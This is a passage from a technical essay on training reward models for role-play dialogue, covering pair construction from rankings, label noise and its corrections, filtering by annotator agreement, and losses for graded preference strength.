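These numbers depend on how far apart the replies are in quality. If the gaps were twice as large, the error rate between true neighbours would drop from 32 to 19 per cent. Five samples from the same dialogue model could easily be closer together than in the example, which would make adjacent pairs even noisier.

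There is a second reason for a slow start, and it applies even when the annotator makes no mistakes. In the adjacent set, each middle reply wins once and loses once. When all five scores are equal, the two pushes have the same strength and cancel:

| Net push on each score, starting equal | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacent | +0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Best/worst | +2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
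| All | +2 | +1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |

At this point the four adjacent pairs together have the same effect as a single pair, A against E. The middle replies begin to separate only after the ends have moved. Once A is ahead, B's loss to A is less surprising, so it pushes B down less than B's win over C pushes it up. Ding and colleagues say that learning from local comparisons keeps the ranking from spreading across the whole set, and this cancellation in the middle is one way that could happen. Best/worst pairs also cancel in the middle, but they push the two ends apart four times as hard per ranking, or a little over twice as hard per pair.

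Training can still succeed despite both effects. The expected gradient for adjacent pairs still points the right way, and more data or more steps should eventually put the middle of the ranking in the correct order. Optimisers such as Adam, which are standard for language models, also rescale uniformly small gradients, though they can't remove the noise from contradictory labels.

The difference in training steps is a serious confound. With the reported batch size of 256, two epochs come to about 1,100 updates for the adjacent set, 1,700 for best/worst and 2,300 for all pairs. The adjacent version had less than half as much training as the full version, and its labels were noisier. Using identical hyperparameters doesn't make the comparison fair, because noisier data may need a lower learning rate or a larger batch. A better test would sample 140,000 pairs from the full set and train on them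 for the same number of steps as the adjacent set. It would also help to train on pairs two places apart (AC, BD, CE). In the example, these have wider gaps than adjacent pairs but are even fewer, so if they did well, the problem with adjacent pairs would be how close they are rather than how few.

The full set contains every adjacent pair, so adjacent pairs aren't harmful in themselves. The problem must come from training on them alone, or on so few pairs.

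Adjacent pairs could still produce literally "weak gradients" if replies with neighbouring ranks have similar internal representations. Xie and colleagues confirmed that, among pairs with nearly the same prediction error, the gradient grows with the distance between the two representations. But replies that are close in quality need not have similar representations. Radek's brush-off and his confession are close in quality and have almost nothing else in common, while Xie and colleagues give the example of two nearly identical coding answers, one of which contains a decisive error. They propose dividing each pair's loss by its representation distance, relative to a running average. If that made training on adjacent pairs work, it would support Ding and colleagues' explanation, but the RoleRM paper reports neither representation distances nor gradient sizes.

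### Ten pairs from one judgment

Ten pairs from one ranking carry much less information than ten separate judgments. Suppose the true order is A, B, C, D, E, but the annotator misreads E and puts it first. All four comparisons that involve E are then wrong, which is four of the ten pairs in the full set and four of the seven best/worst pairs. In the adjacent set, only one pair in four is wrong, because E is compared only with A. Best/worst pairs have the lowest error rate when errors are spread evenly, but they depend heavily on the choices of best and worst response, which annotators make first under the RoleRM guideline.

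According to *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023), a ranking of $K$ items under the Plackett–Luce model provides $K/2$ independent comparisons, rounded down. For five replies that is two, such as A against B and C against D, if the researcher chooses the pairs before seeing the ranking. The other eight pairs add information, but less than eight new judgments would. *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model* (2023) confirms that researchers can treat all the pairs from a ranking as if they were Bradley–Terry comparisons, though this ignores the dependence among them.

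OpenAI split rankings into all their pairs for InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF, in 2022. A ranking of five replies gives ten pairs, with each reply in four of them. If a developer shuffles the pairs into one large pool, the model trains on each reply four times per epoch, in different batches, and eight times over two epochs. This repetition makes it easier for the model to memorise particular replies, which could explain why RoleRM's full version got worse in its third epoch. Ding and colleagues suggest noisy annotations, and both explanations could be true. Developers can reduce the repetition by keeping all ten pairs from a ranking in the same batch and averaging their losses, so that each ranking counts once. This also takes less compute, because the model scores each of the five replies once, whereas separate pairs would require twenty scores.

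The alternative is to skip the pairs and fit the ranking directly. If $r_1$ to $r_K$ are the scores of the replies in ranked order, the listwise loss is the negative logarithm of the ranking's Plackett–Luce probability:

$$L = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log \frac{e^{r_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r_j}}$$

With two replies, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. Lambert reports that the early RLHF models Starling 7B and 34B used a loss of this form. Starting from equal scores, the loss pushes the five replies' scores by +0.80, +0.55, +0.22, −0.28 and −1.28, so the middle replies start to separate immediately.

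*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) compares the listwise loss with InstructGPT's method of splitting each ranking into all its pairs. Both methods converge on the true reward function, but with enough data the listwise estimate varies less from sample to sample. The proof assumes that rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model and that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, whereas training a reward model usually changes the features as well. The result gives a reason to expect the listwise loss to make better use of the same rankings, but it does not show that the gain is noticeable for a language model.

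Ding and colleagues say that listwise losses are often unstable on subjective data, but don't include one in their comparison. The Plackett–Luce model may also fit their annotators poorly, because it describes someone who ranks from the top down, while RoleRM's annotators picked the best, then the worst, then filled in the middle. People who choose in that order may be more reliable at the bottom of the ranking than the model implies.

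The choice of pairs also affects whether the learned gaps between scores have the right size. Zhao and Xia (2018), in *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models*, worked out which cuts recover the true scores when many rankings of the same items are available. Under the Plackett–Luce model, a cut that pairs the reply in a given position with any lower reply must pair it with every lower reply, at equal weight. If the noise in people's judgments is Gaussian, only the full set of pairs with equal weights works, and this set also meets the Plackett–Luce condition. Adjacent pairs and best/worst pairs meet neither condition.

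Adjacent pairs are biased because the annotator's mistakes help decide which pairs appear. Take three replies with qualities 1, 0 and −1. The best beats the worst in 88 per cent of all rankings, but in only 81 per cent of rankings that place the two next to each other, because an annotator who puts them side by side has probably misjudged something. A Bradley–Terry model trained on those labels alone would estimate a gap of 1.4, when the true gap is 2. The order is still right, so this bias can't explain why adjacent pairs failed to train. It matters more to anyone who reads the size of the gap as the strength of a preference.

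### Turning ratings into pairs

Many datasets contain a separate rating for each reply but no ranking. To use them with a Bradley–Terry loss, developers must decide which rating differences count as a preference.

The usual safeguard is to keep only pairs whose ratings differ by a minimum amount. Suppose two replies are equally good and each rating, on a 100-point scale, has random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. A minimum difference of 15 points would still turn 29 per cent of such pairs into preferences, all due to rating error. A minimum of 30 would cut this to 3 per cent, but it would also remove most pairs with a real but modest difference, which are the hardest for a reward model.

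Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026), in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, use pairs with both large and small score differences. They work on mathematical reasoning, where a language model scores each solution between 0 and 1. To teach a model which of eight strategies suits a problem, they pair the best-scoring solution with each of the others, which uses 7 of the 28 possible pairs. To improve solutions within a strategy, they choose pairs so that 45 per cent have score differences of at least 0.30, 30 per cent have differences between 0.15 and 0.30, and 25 per cent have smaller ones. This approach would transfer to role-play, though a judge's scores for charm are probably less reliable than its scores for a proof.

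Like Ding and colleagues, they describe their supervision as continuous. They argue that training recovers the utility scores, so the gap between two learned rewards equals the gap between the two scores. That holds if labels are drawn at random, with odds set by the difference in score. But in the pairs they describe, the higher-scoring solution always wins, and hard labels alone set no upper limit on the gap between learned rewards. They still report a roughly linear relation between learned reward and utility in practice.

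Developers can handle ties in three ways. Dropping them is simple but removes the evidence that two replies are equally good. Keeping them with a soft label of 0.5 gives a gradient of $\sigma(d) - 0.5$, so training pulls the two scores together. Forcing a winner is the worst option because each label pushes equal scores apart with a strength of 0.5 in a random direction, even though the expected gradient is zero. A ranking without ties has the same effect whenever two replies are equally good, and such replies will usually be adjacent in the ranking.

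When annotators rate several qualities, a developer also has to combine the ratings. For their later training data, Ding and colleagues took pairs from HelpSteer2, a general dataset with ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and kept only the 6,500 pairs in which all five ratings favoured the same response. For their own test set, they required only that the chosen response be better on at least one dimension and no worse on the rest.

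Ding and colleagues don't say whether their strict rule counts a higher verbosity rating in a response's favour. If it does, every pair they kept trains the model to prefer the more verbose response, even though their own annotators marked such replies down.

Both rules remove pairs in which each reply is better at something. This makes the labels more consistent, since annotators disagree most about such trade-offs. But it also leaves the model without direct evidence of how much people value fidelity relative to plot, which pairs like Radek's brush-off and confession would provide.

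## What inconsistent labels do, and what filtering repairs

The damage from wrong labels depends on their pattern as well as their number. If errors fall at random, a reward model learns smaller gaps between replies but still ranks them correctly, given enough data. If errors favour one kind of reply, the model can learn the wrong ranking, and more data will only reinforce it. Filtering can remove errors, but it can also remove labels that reflect real differences of taste, because the two are hard to tell apart when each pair has only one or a few labels.

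### Random flips shrink the gaps

Suppose a share $p$ of careful judgments favour reply A over reply B, and random slips then reverse a fraction $e$ of all the labels. A wins in the data when a judgment for A survives or when a slip reverses a judgment for B:

$$p_{\text{obs}} = p(1-e) + (1-p)e = p(1-2e) + e$$

If $p$ is 0.8 and $e$ is 0.2, the observed share is 0.68. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to many such labels learns a gap of 0.75, when the true gap is 1.39. Subtracting one half from both sides shows what happens to the order:

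$$p_{\text{obs}} - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

As long as $e$ is below one half, the better reply keeps its majority. The sizes of the gaps fare worse:

| Careful judgments for A | True gap | Share after 20% flips | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 56% | 0.24 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 68% | 0.75 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 77% | 1.21 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 79% | 1.35 |

No reply can win more than 80 per cent of these labels, so no learned gap can exceed 1.39. The flips therefore shrink the gaps most in the clearest cases. A reply in which Radek forgets that he works in a pharmacy scores much closer to merely dull replies than it should.

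Flipped labels also make it harder to establish which reply is better. For the pair with $p = 0.8$, developers need about 3.8 times as many labels to reach the same confidence at a flip rate of 20 per cent, and almost 40 times as many at 40 per cent.

### Correcting for a known error rate

If developers know $e$, they can correct the loss for the distortion. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a correction for DPO that takes $(1-e)$ times the loss for the recorded label, subtracts $e$ times the loss for the opposite label, and divides by $1-2e$. On average, the result equals the loss on clean labels. At $e = 0.5$, the labels contain no information and the denominator is zero.

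Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, build the flips into the reward model's prediction instead. With $d$ as the reward gap and $a = e/(1-e)$, their loss is

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{d} + a}{e^{d} + 1}$$

where $e^{d}$ is the exponential function and not the error rate. Apart from a constant, this is the negative log-likelihood of the label after flipping. It mainly changes how training treats labels that the model finds very surprising. If the model scores the recorded winner 4 points below the loser, the ordinary loss pushes with a strength of 0.98, close to its maximum. With $e$ set to 0.2, the corrected loss pushes with a strength of only 0.05, in effect treating the label as a mistake.

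Wang and colleagues' correction assumes that, without noise, everyone would prefer the same reply in every pair, which is hard to accept for subjective dialogue. Under that assumption, setting $e$ too high is safe, and they present this as a practical advantage because nobody knows the true rate. But an observed share of 80 per cent could come from a unanimous preference with 20 per cent errors or from a real 80–20 split with no errors, and nobody can tell which from the labels alone. Radek's confession had 62 per cent of the vote. If $e$ is set to 0.4, the corrected model can't predict an observed share above 60 per cent, so it keeps widening the gap between the two replies' scores and ends up treating the confession as everyone's choice.

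### What happens when researchers add noise

Wang and colleagues tested their loss on a helpfulness subset of Anthropic's HH dataset, a public collection of human choices between assistant replies. They reversed a further 0, 20 or 40 per cent of the labels and trained reward models on the result. Each reward model then picked the best of 20 replies from a dialogue model, and GPT-5 compared the pick with the dialogue model's ordinary reply. The figures are the percentage of comparisons that the pick won:

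| Base model | Loss | No added flips | 20% added | 40% added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Ordinary | 80.0 | 78.3 | 69.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Corrected | 81.4 | 78.9 | 72.6 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | Ordinary | 63.4 | 55.5 | 43.9 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | Corrected | 67.6 | 61.8 | 58.2 |

Randomly flipping 20 per cent of the labels barely hurt the larger model, as the derivation would suggest for a large dataset. Errors in the original labels help explain the steep fall at 40 per cent. If a quarter of the labels were already wrong, reversing 40 per cent at random brings the share of wrong labels to 45 per cent, which leaves very little signal.

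The correction helped in every row, but by only 0.6 to 2.9 points for the Llama model, and the reported win rates have no error bars. It also helped when the researchers flipped no labels. They take this as evidence that it removes noise already in the data, which is plausible. But the corrected loss also gives less weight to the choices of people with unusual tastes, and a test with a single judge can't detect that harm.

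*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found a similar pattern. A reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, a general test set, stayed at about 0.80 when a quarter of its training labels were random. It fell to 0.757 when half were random and 0.532 when all were. A random label still favours the right reply about half the time, so randomising half the labels reverses about a quarter of them. Accuracy fell least on safety questions, probably because those preferences are clearer. Judgments of character and tone are more likely to resemble the categories where accuracy fell further.

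*PaTaRM* (2025) reports that a Bradley–Terry reward model's performance declined steadily as random label flips increased and fell to chance under severe noise. It attributes this to the model having to fit contradictory labels with a single score. But contradictory labels alone don't cause a collapse, since they only move the learned score gap towards the observed share of preferences. Any method that learns only from the labels should fall to chance as the flip rate nears one half.

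### Errors on close pairs

People mislabel some pairs more often than others, so Sun and colleagues modelled annotators who err more when two replies are close in quality. They used an existing reward model as a stand-in for human judgment and labelled each pair correctly with probability $\sigma(\beta \Delta r)$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference between the model's scores for the two replies and $\beta$ sets how careful the annotator is. Six values of $\beta$, from 10 down to 0.5, gave error rates from 5 to 38 per cent. They used 40,000 labels per condition and repeated each condition with six dialogue models, Anthropic's helpful and harmless datasets, and five random seeds.

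They compared Bradley–Terry training with a simpler classification method. The classifier sees one reply at a time, predicts whether that reply won its comparison, and uses the log-odds of winning as the reward score. Each trained reward model then picked the reply it scored highest out of 500, and the stand-in judge scored that reply.

Bradley–Terry did better than the classifiers when fewer than about 10 per cent of labels were wrong. As the error rate rose, the classifiers' performance fell less, and they overtook Bradley–Terry. Human annotators often agree 60 to 75 per cent of the time, so many real datasets probably have enough errors to favour the classifiers.

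The result is surprising, because the simulated labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Multiplying every score difference by $\beta$ just rescales the scores, so a careless annotator shrinks all the gaps in proportion without capping the probability of a correct label. With unlimited data, Bradley–Terry should recover the right order at every noise level. Its weakness here is therefore more likely due to limited data or training details than to the wrong model of error. The experiment also doesn't test disagreement over taste, since every label came from the same judge.

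### Errors with a direction

Random slips reverse labels for A and labels for B at the same rate. If the rates differ, the formula becomes

$$p_{\text{obs}} = p(1-e_A) + (1-p)e_B$$

where $e_A$ is the chance of reversing a judgment for A and $e_B$ the chance of reversing a judgment for B. Suppose 60 per cent of careful judgments favour the shorter of two replies. Hurried annotators mistake length for effort and reverse a quarter of those judgments, but none of the others. The shorter reply now wins only 45 per cent of the labels, so the order has changed, although just 15 per cent of the labels are wrong. If the same 15 per cent had been spread at random, the shorter reply would still have won 57 per cent.

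A minority of annotators can reverse which reply the labels favour. Suppose careful annotators prefer the shorter reply 60 per cent of the time. If one annotator in five always picks the longer reply instead, the shorter reply's share of the labels falls to 48 per cent. If that annotator chose at random, the share would be 58 per cent. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of annotators in one dataset gave lower harm scores than the rest, which suggests that some inconsistency in real labels is systematic rather than random.

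*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) simulates this kind of error by flipping labels in Anthropic's HH dataset according to length, so that shorter replies appear better. Its training method gives less weight to pairs whose reward gap is fragile, and in its tests these pairs included more of the flipped labels. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates a separate flip probability for each pair from the lengths of the replies and the reward gap. It trains the language model briefly, uses that model to fit the flip probabilities, and then alternates between updating the model and the probabilities.

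Estimating a rate for each pair is more realistic than assuming one rate for all of them, but it requires a way to tell which labels are wrong, which here is the early model. If that model has learned a bias towards long replies, it will tend to flag correct labels that contradict the bias. A length-based estimate also can't establish that choosing the shorter reply was an error, since many people like short replies.

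### What a majority vote adds

The usual remedy is to ask more people. If every annotator independently picks the better reply with probability $q$, two of them agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$. Agreement of 70 per cent therefore implies that $q$ is about 0.82. A majority of three is right with probability

$$q^3 + 3q^2(1-q)$$

which is about 0.91, and a majority of five reaches 0.95. A vote of three thus halves the error rate, at three times the cost.

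This calculation assumes that all pairs are equally difficult and that one annotator's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Suppose instead that annotators agree 90 per cent of the time on half the pairs and guess on the other half. Overall agreement is still 70 per cent, but a single label is now right 72 per cent of the time and a majority vote of three 75 per cent, because voting can't improve on guesses. If annotators share a bias that makes each wrong 60 per cent of the time on some pair, a vote of three is wrong 65 per cent of the time.

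*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI paper on training models to write summaries, provides a rare check on how well voting corrects inconsistent labels. Taking the most common label from three people raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 per cent. The gain looks small partly because the researchers were noisy judges too, and agreed with each other only about 73 per cent of the time. If the labelers' errors were independent, the vote should have raised agreement to about 78 per cent. If they had guessed on half the pairs, the gain would have been about 2 points instead of 5. Voting on summaries therefore seems to have worked nearly as well as it would with independent errors, though the check is rough because the figures come from different sets of comparisons.

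There is less reason to expect this in role-play, where people may differ because they want different things. Close pairs also cause problems in other media. *SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) had five people judge generated videos. Raw agreement was 55 per cent when they compared two videos and 77 per cent when they passed or failed one video on a specific criterion. The comparison seems to have offered three answers, which lowers raw agreement, but a gap remained after correction for chance (kappa was 0.35 for comparisons and 0.49 for pass/fail judgments).

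OpenAI usually collected one label per comparison anyway, to cover more comparisons. On the simple assumptions above, three labels on three different pairs carry about 0.93 bits of information in total, compared with 0.57 for a majority vote of three labels on one pair. Voting makes more sense when new pairs are scarce, or when a few confident mistakes would be harmful.

### How RoleRM filtered its rankings

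After finding that training on best/worst and all pairs was unsteady, Ding and colleagues cleaned the data in stages:

| Version | Change to the training data | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| BW-pure and FULL-pure | Majority votes and a second check remove uncertain samples | Steadier training and higher validation performance |
| FULL-pure with re-annotation | Experts jointly recheck the best and worst replies in uncertain cases and restore those they can confirm | Further improvement |
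| Final RoleRM | About 50,000 role-play samples and 106,500 general preference pairs join the human-labelled pairs | Gains in all seven benchmark categories |

FULL-pure reached its best performance sooner than the unfiltered version and stayed there, whereas BW-pure still fluctuated around its best score. The final human-labelled set has about 205,000 pairs, compared with 290,000 before filtering. If it was built from the all-pairs version, as the sequence suggests, it has about 29 per cent fewer pairs, even after the experts restored some.

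The first stage is the best evidence in the paper that cleaner labels help. The role-play sources and the base model appear to have stayed the same, and training improved even though the dataset shrank. But uncertain samples are mostly pairs of replies close in quality, so filtering them out also left wider gaps between the replies in the pure versions. That would steady training even if every removed label had been correct. If the validation pairs went through the same filter, they became easier too. Removing the same number of pairs at random, and testing every version on one unfiltered set, would have helped to separate these effects.

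In the OpenAI summary project, researchers agreed about 80 per cent of the time on the easiest comparisons, but about 95 per cent of the time when they discussed comparisons with each other. Discussion can help someone notice a line they missed in the character profile, but it also lets one confident person persuade the rest. Either way, the judgments are no longer independent, so the higher agreement isn't by itself evidence of higher accuracy.

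### Does consistency matter more than where the data come from?

Ding and colleagues trained the final version from scratch on the full mix, which included general pairs from three public collections: 6,500 from HelpSteer2, 80,000 from Skywork and 20,000 from Tülu 3. They conclude from the results that careful, consistent labelling matters more than whether the data came from a subjective domain.

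The experiment can't support that comparison. The last stage added about 156,500 examples to the existing 205,000, which enlarged the dataset by roughly three quarters and also changed its sources, topics and quality. A third of the added examples were role-play. The paper doesn't report results for a model trained on general data alone, or for one trained on inconsistent data of the same size. A fair test would require training four models on equal numbers of pairs, using role-play and general data, each with and without filtering.

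In the paper's own results, however, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 scored 52 per cent on RoleRMBench, barely better than guessing. Skywork had trained it on the same 80,000 pairs, starting from the same base model as RoleRM. General preference data may well be a useful addition to role-play data, but training on this collection alone wasn't enough for the model to learn the task.

The added role-play data also resemble the test. Some of the source datasets contain only the original human-written dialogue, so the researchers generated alternatives to make preference pairs. They built part of RoleRMBench in much the same way, from some of the same datasets. They kept the training and test examples separate, but a model could still have learned to tell original lines from generated ones. They paraphrased the human-written lines in the test, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

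The quality of the replies matters independently of the labels. Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization*, varied the quality of the response texts in a preference dataset and found a large effect on models trained with DPO and a smaller one on models trained through a reward model. When both replies in a pair are poor, DPO still trains the model to make one of them more probable, even if the label is correct. The paper's remedy is to discard a pair when a reward model scores the dialogue model's own reply above the preferred one. Reply quality is probably a minor confound for RoleRM, but it would matter more to a developer who reused the same pairs for DPO.

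### When the discarded labels were right

Filtering by agreement assumes that disagreement is a sign of error. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined this assumption in two datasets that kept each annotator's answer. Annotators disagreed about which reply was better in 39 per cent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs where everyone's preference was slight or absent. In 11 per cent of all MultiPref pairs and 15 per cent of all HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators strongly preferred opposite replies. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these labels would wrongly treat such pairs as near-ties.

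The researchers then sorted a sample of the disagreements by cause, allowing more than one cause for each:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |

One of the prompts, which is close to role-play, asks the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one reply, the model introduces itself in character as a robust and scalable server. In the other, it displays a command prompt and waits. Both are sensible readings of the request, and a filter that requires agreement would probably drop the pair.

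Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preference rather than annotator error, and their results are strong evidence against treating all disagreement as noise. However, they sorted the disagreements using their own judgment and agreed with one another only moderately (a kappa of about 0.6). Some checking is still worthwhile, because up to a quarter of the disagreements in the table involved a fault in a reply that some annotators may have missed.

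Filtering distorts the learned gaps even if it never changes the order. Suppose three people drawn at random judge each pair, and developers keep only unanimous pairs. The odds that a surviving pair favours A are

$$\frac{p^3}{(1-p)^3} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^3$$

so the gap in the surviving data is exactly three times the true one. Comparisons like Radek's, with 62 per cent for the confession, survive 29 per cent of the time, and 81 per cent of the survivors favour the confession. The gap grows from 0.49 to 1.47. Pairs with a 95–5 split survive 86 per cent of the time. The filtered data therefore contain few divisive pairs, and make those few look nearly settled. Majority voting without discarding has a milder effect, raising the confession's share from 62 to 68 per cent.

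Zhang and colleagues found the same direction of change in trained models. On MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed, a Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels gave the preferred reply an average probability of 0.79, compared with 0.67 for one trained on every annotator's label. Even on pairs that most annotators called a tie, the averages were 0.66 and 0.58.

Filtering out evenly divided pairs is reasonable if the aim is to learn what most people like. These pairs add noise to training and don't push the model in either direction on average, so dropping them loses little. Sun and colleagues found some support for this in simulation. Reward models trained on pairs made from the two middle-ranked replies out of ten often failed to improve the choice of replies, while training on the highest- and lowest-scored replies worked much better. A developer who only wants to catch role confusion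 and broken plots may be right to prefer clear pairs.

The problem appears when the model later scores a divisive pair. If the clear pairs mostly reward replies that keep a conversation going, the model will learn to favor such replies and will score Radek's confession well above his brush-off, because its training data contains little evidence that many readers prefer him guarded. A benchmark built from clear pairs won't reveal this. Ding and colleagues kept 172 of an initial 1,000 pairs for RoleRMBench. An automatic filter removed 287, and a check of 150 rejected pairs suggested that nearly all were rightly rejected. Human annotators removed the other 541, partly by comparing the quality of the replies.

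Developers can instead keep disagreement as information by training on each annotator's label separately, using the share of votes as a soft label, or having the reward model predict how widely opinions will vary. Training on separate labels isn't enough by itself. Zhang and colleagues measured how well reward models can identify divisive pairs, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With a small gap between two replies' scores taken as a sign of disagreement, Bradley–Terry models scored 0.46 on MultiPref when trained on majority labels and 0.44 when trained on all labels. A model that gives each reply a single score has to generalise from one pair to another, so if longer replies usually win, it will score the longer reply higher even where readers are split.

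A model that predicted both an average reward and a spread had a modest ability to detect disagreement, scoring 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and was as accurate as the Bradley–Terry models at choosing the preferred reply. It requires several labels per pair, with each annotator's answer preserved. Ding and colleagues drew their 6,500 pairs from the public release of HelpSteer2, which had already left out the samples with high disagreement.

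## Training on the strength of a preference

A reply that everyone finds slightly better gets the same hard label as one that everyone finds far better. Graded labels can record the difference, and developers can include them in the loss in several ways. How much graded labels help depends on what the grades measured and on the interpretation of them built into the loss.

### Where grades come from

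Developers grade the strength of a preference using strength scales, vote shares and score differences. On a strength scale, one annotator rates how much better the preferred reply is. A vote share is the fraction of annotators who preferred it. A score difference is one reply's rating minus the other's. For a language-model judge, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, suggest averaging its answers to repeated queries, asking it for a number, or reading off the probability it gives to each verdict.

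These sources measure different things. Suppose two versions of Radek's brush-off differ by one clumsy word. Nearly everyone would prefer the cleaner version, but only slightly, so the vote share is close to 100 per cent and the strength is low. The brush-off and the confession split readers 62 to 38, yet people on both sides may feel strongly. A developer who turns "slightly better" into a 75 per cent vote share assumes that strength and vote share rise together.

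The annotation guideline also affects the grade. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) collected strength labels for general assistant replies. Annotators chose "slightly better" when the difference was minor or a matter of personal preference, and "much better" when, for example, one reply was correct and the other wasn't. If two replies seemed tied, annotators were to prefer the shorter one, so some "slightly better" labels would record only which reply was shorter. An annotator following these instructions who preferred Radek's confession to his brush-off, or the reverse, would have to choose "slightly better" however strongly they felt, because the choice is a matter of taste.

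### Four losses applied to one pair

Suppose an annotator labels one reply "slightly better" than another, and the model scores the preferred reply higher by $d = 0.5$. With a hard label, the loss is $-\log\sigma(d)$, which pushes the two scores apart with a gradient of magnitude 0.38.

Meta used a fixed margin for each category in Llama 2, a language model it released in 2023:

$$L = -\log\sigma(d - m)$$

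*Beyond Binary Preferences* reports that Meta tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better", as one set. A "slightly better" pair then needs a reward gap of 1 to have the same loss as a pair with no margin at a gap of 0. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, report that Meta later simplified its approach for Llama 3, still collecting four levels but merging the top two and discarding the rest.

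A strength-weighted loss multiplies the ordinary loss by a weight $w$:

$$L = -w\log\sigma(d)$$

Wang and colleagues set $w$ to 3 for "much better", 2 for "better" and 1 for "slightly better". Setting $w$ to 3 is equivalent to showing the model the same pair three times.

With a soft label $s$, the loss is the cross-entropy between $s$ and the model's predicted probability:

$$L = -s\log\sigma(d) - (1-s)\log\sigma(-d)$$

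*Beyond Binary Preferences* gives 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as example labels for four strengths of preference. The gradient of the loss with respect to the reward gap $d$ is $\sigma(d) - s$, where $s$ is the label, so it is zero when the predicted probability $\sigma(d)$ equals the label.

Ordinal regression leaves the numbers to training. It places thresholds along the scale of reward gaps and treats each category as the band between two of them. For a label whose band runs from $a$ to $b$, the loss is

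$$L = -\log\big[\sigma(b-d) - \sigma(a-d)\big]$$

The model learns the thresholds together with the scores. *Beyond Binary Preferences* proves that a model that puts every training pair in the right band can lower the loss indefinitely by scaling up the scores and thresholds together. The paper therefore penalizes large thresholds during training. The thresholds can be symmetric, so that "slightly better" means the same whichever reply appears first, or the model can learn the thresholds for each side separately.

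Suppose training has put the "slightly better" band between 0.5 and 1.5. The table shows how each loss acts on the example pair, and what it would do if the gap were already 2:

| Loss | Setting for "slightly better" | Loss at gap 0.5 | Push at gap 0.5 | Push at gap 2 | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label | none | 0.47 | 0.38 wider | 0.12 wider | never |
| Fixed margin | $m = 1$ | 0.97 | 0.62 wider | 0.27 wider | never |
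| Strength-weighted | $w = 1$ | 0.47 | 0.38 wider | 0.12 wider | never |
| Soft label | $s = 0.75$ | 0.60 | 0.13 wider | 0.13 narrower | 1.10 |
| Ordinal regression | band 0.5 to 1.5 | 1.47 | 0.23 wider | 0.44 narrower | 1.00 |

The sizes of the losses aren't comparable across rows, but how hard they push the two scores in a pair apart is. Only the soft label and ordinal regression use "slightly better" to keep the gap between the scores small. A margin instead pushes a "slightly better" pair apart harder than a plain hard label would. Both margins and weights are meant to move "much better" pairs further apart than "slightly better" ones.

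The ordinal gradient is $1 - \sigma(a-d) - \sigma(b-d)$, which is zero at the midpoint of the band. The strongest category has no upper threshold, so its loss reduces to $-\log\sigma(d-a)$, which is the margin loss with a learned threshold in place of the margin. The two methods therefore treat clear failures, such as Radek forgetting where he works, the same way, but they differ on close comparisons.

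A fixed margin also distorts reward gaps when annotators disagree. If 75 per cent of them call reply A slightly better and 25 per cent call reply B slightly better, training on hard labels produces a gap of 1.10, which correctly predicts the 75 per cent share. Adding a margin of 1 to every label raises the gap to 1.78 and the predicted share to 86 per cent.

### A vote share is an average of hard labels

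Suppose $M$ annotators judge the same pair and $k$ of them prefer A. The average of their hard-label losses is

$$\frac{-k\log\sigma(d) - (M-k)\log\sigma(-d)}{M} = -s\log\sigma(d) - (1-s)\log\sigma(-d), \qquad s = \frac{k}{M}$$

The right-hand side is the soft-label loss. Training on 100 separate votes on Radek's pair therefore has the same target as training on one soft label of 0.62, and both settle at a gap of 0.49.

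A single vote gives the same loss as the exact share only on average. If the true share is $p$, the gradient from one vote has mean $\sigma(d) - p$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. For Radek's pair at equal scores, the mean gradient has magnitude 0.12 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so the noise in one vote is about four times the signal. Averaging ten votes lowers the standard deviation to 0.15, and using the exact share would remove the noise.

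A soft label made from votes reduces variance without changing what the model should learn. The benefit is largest when the dataset is small and the model sees each pair several times, because a single hard label keeps pushing the scores apart on every pass. But spreading the same number of votes over new pairs would usually provide more information.

None of this automatically applies to a single annotator's rating of "slightly better", because the developer chose the number that represents the feeling the annotator reported.

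### What the ordinal-feedback theorem assumes

Liu and colleagues set out when such numbers are legitimate. Let $Z$ be a label between 0 and 1, drawn from any fixed set of values, such as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Their one assumption is that, for every pair, the label is right on average:

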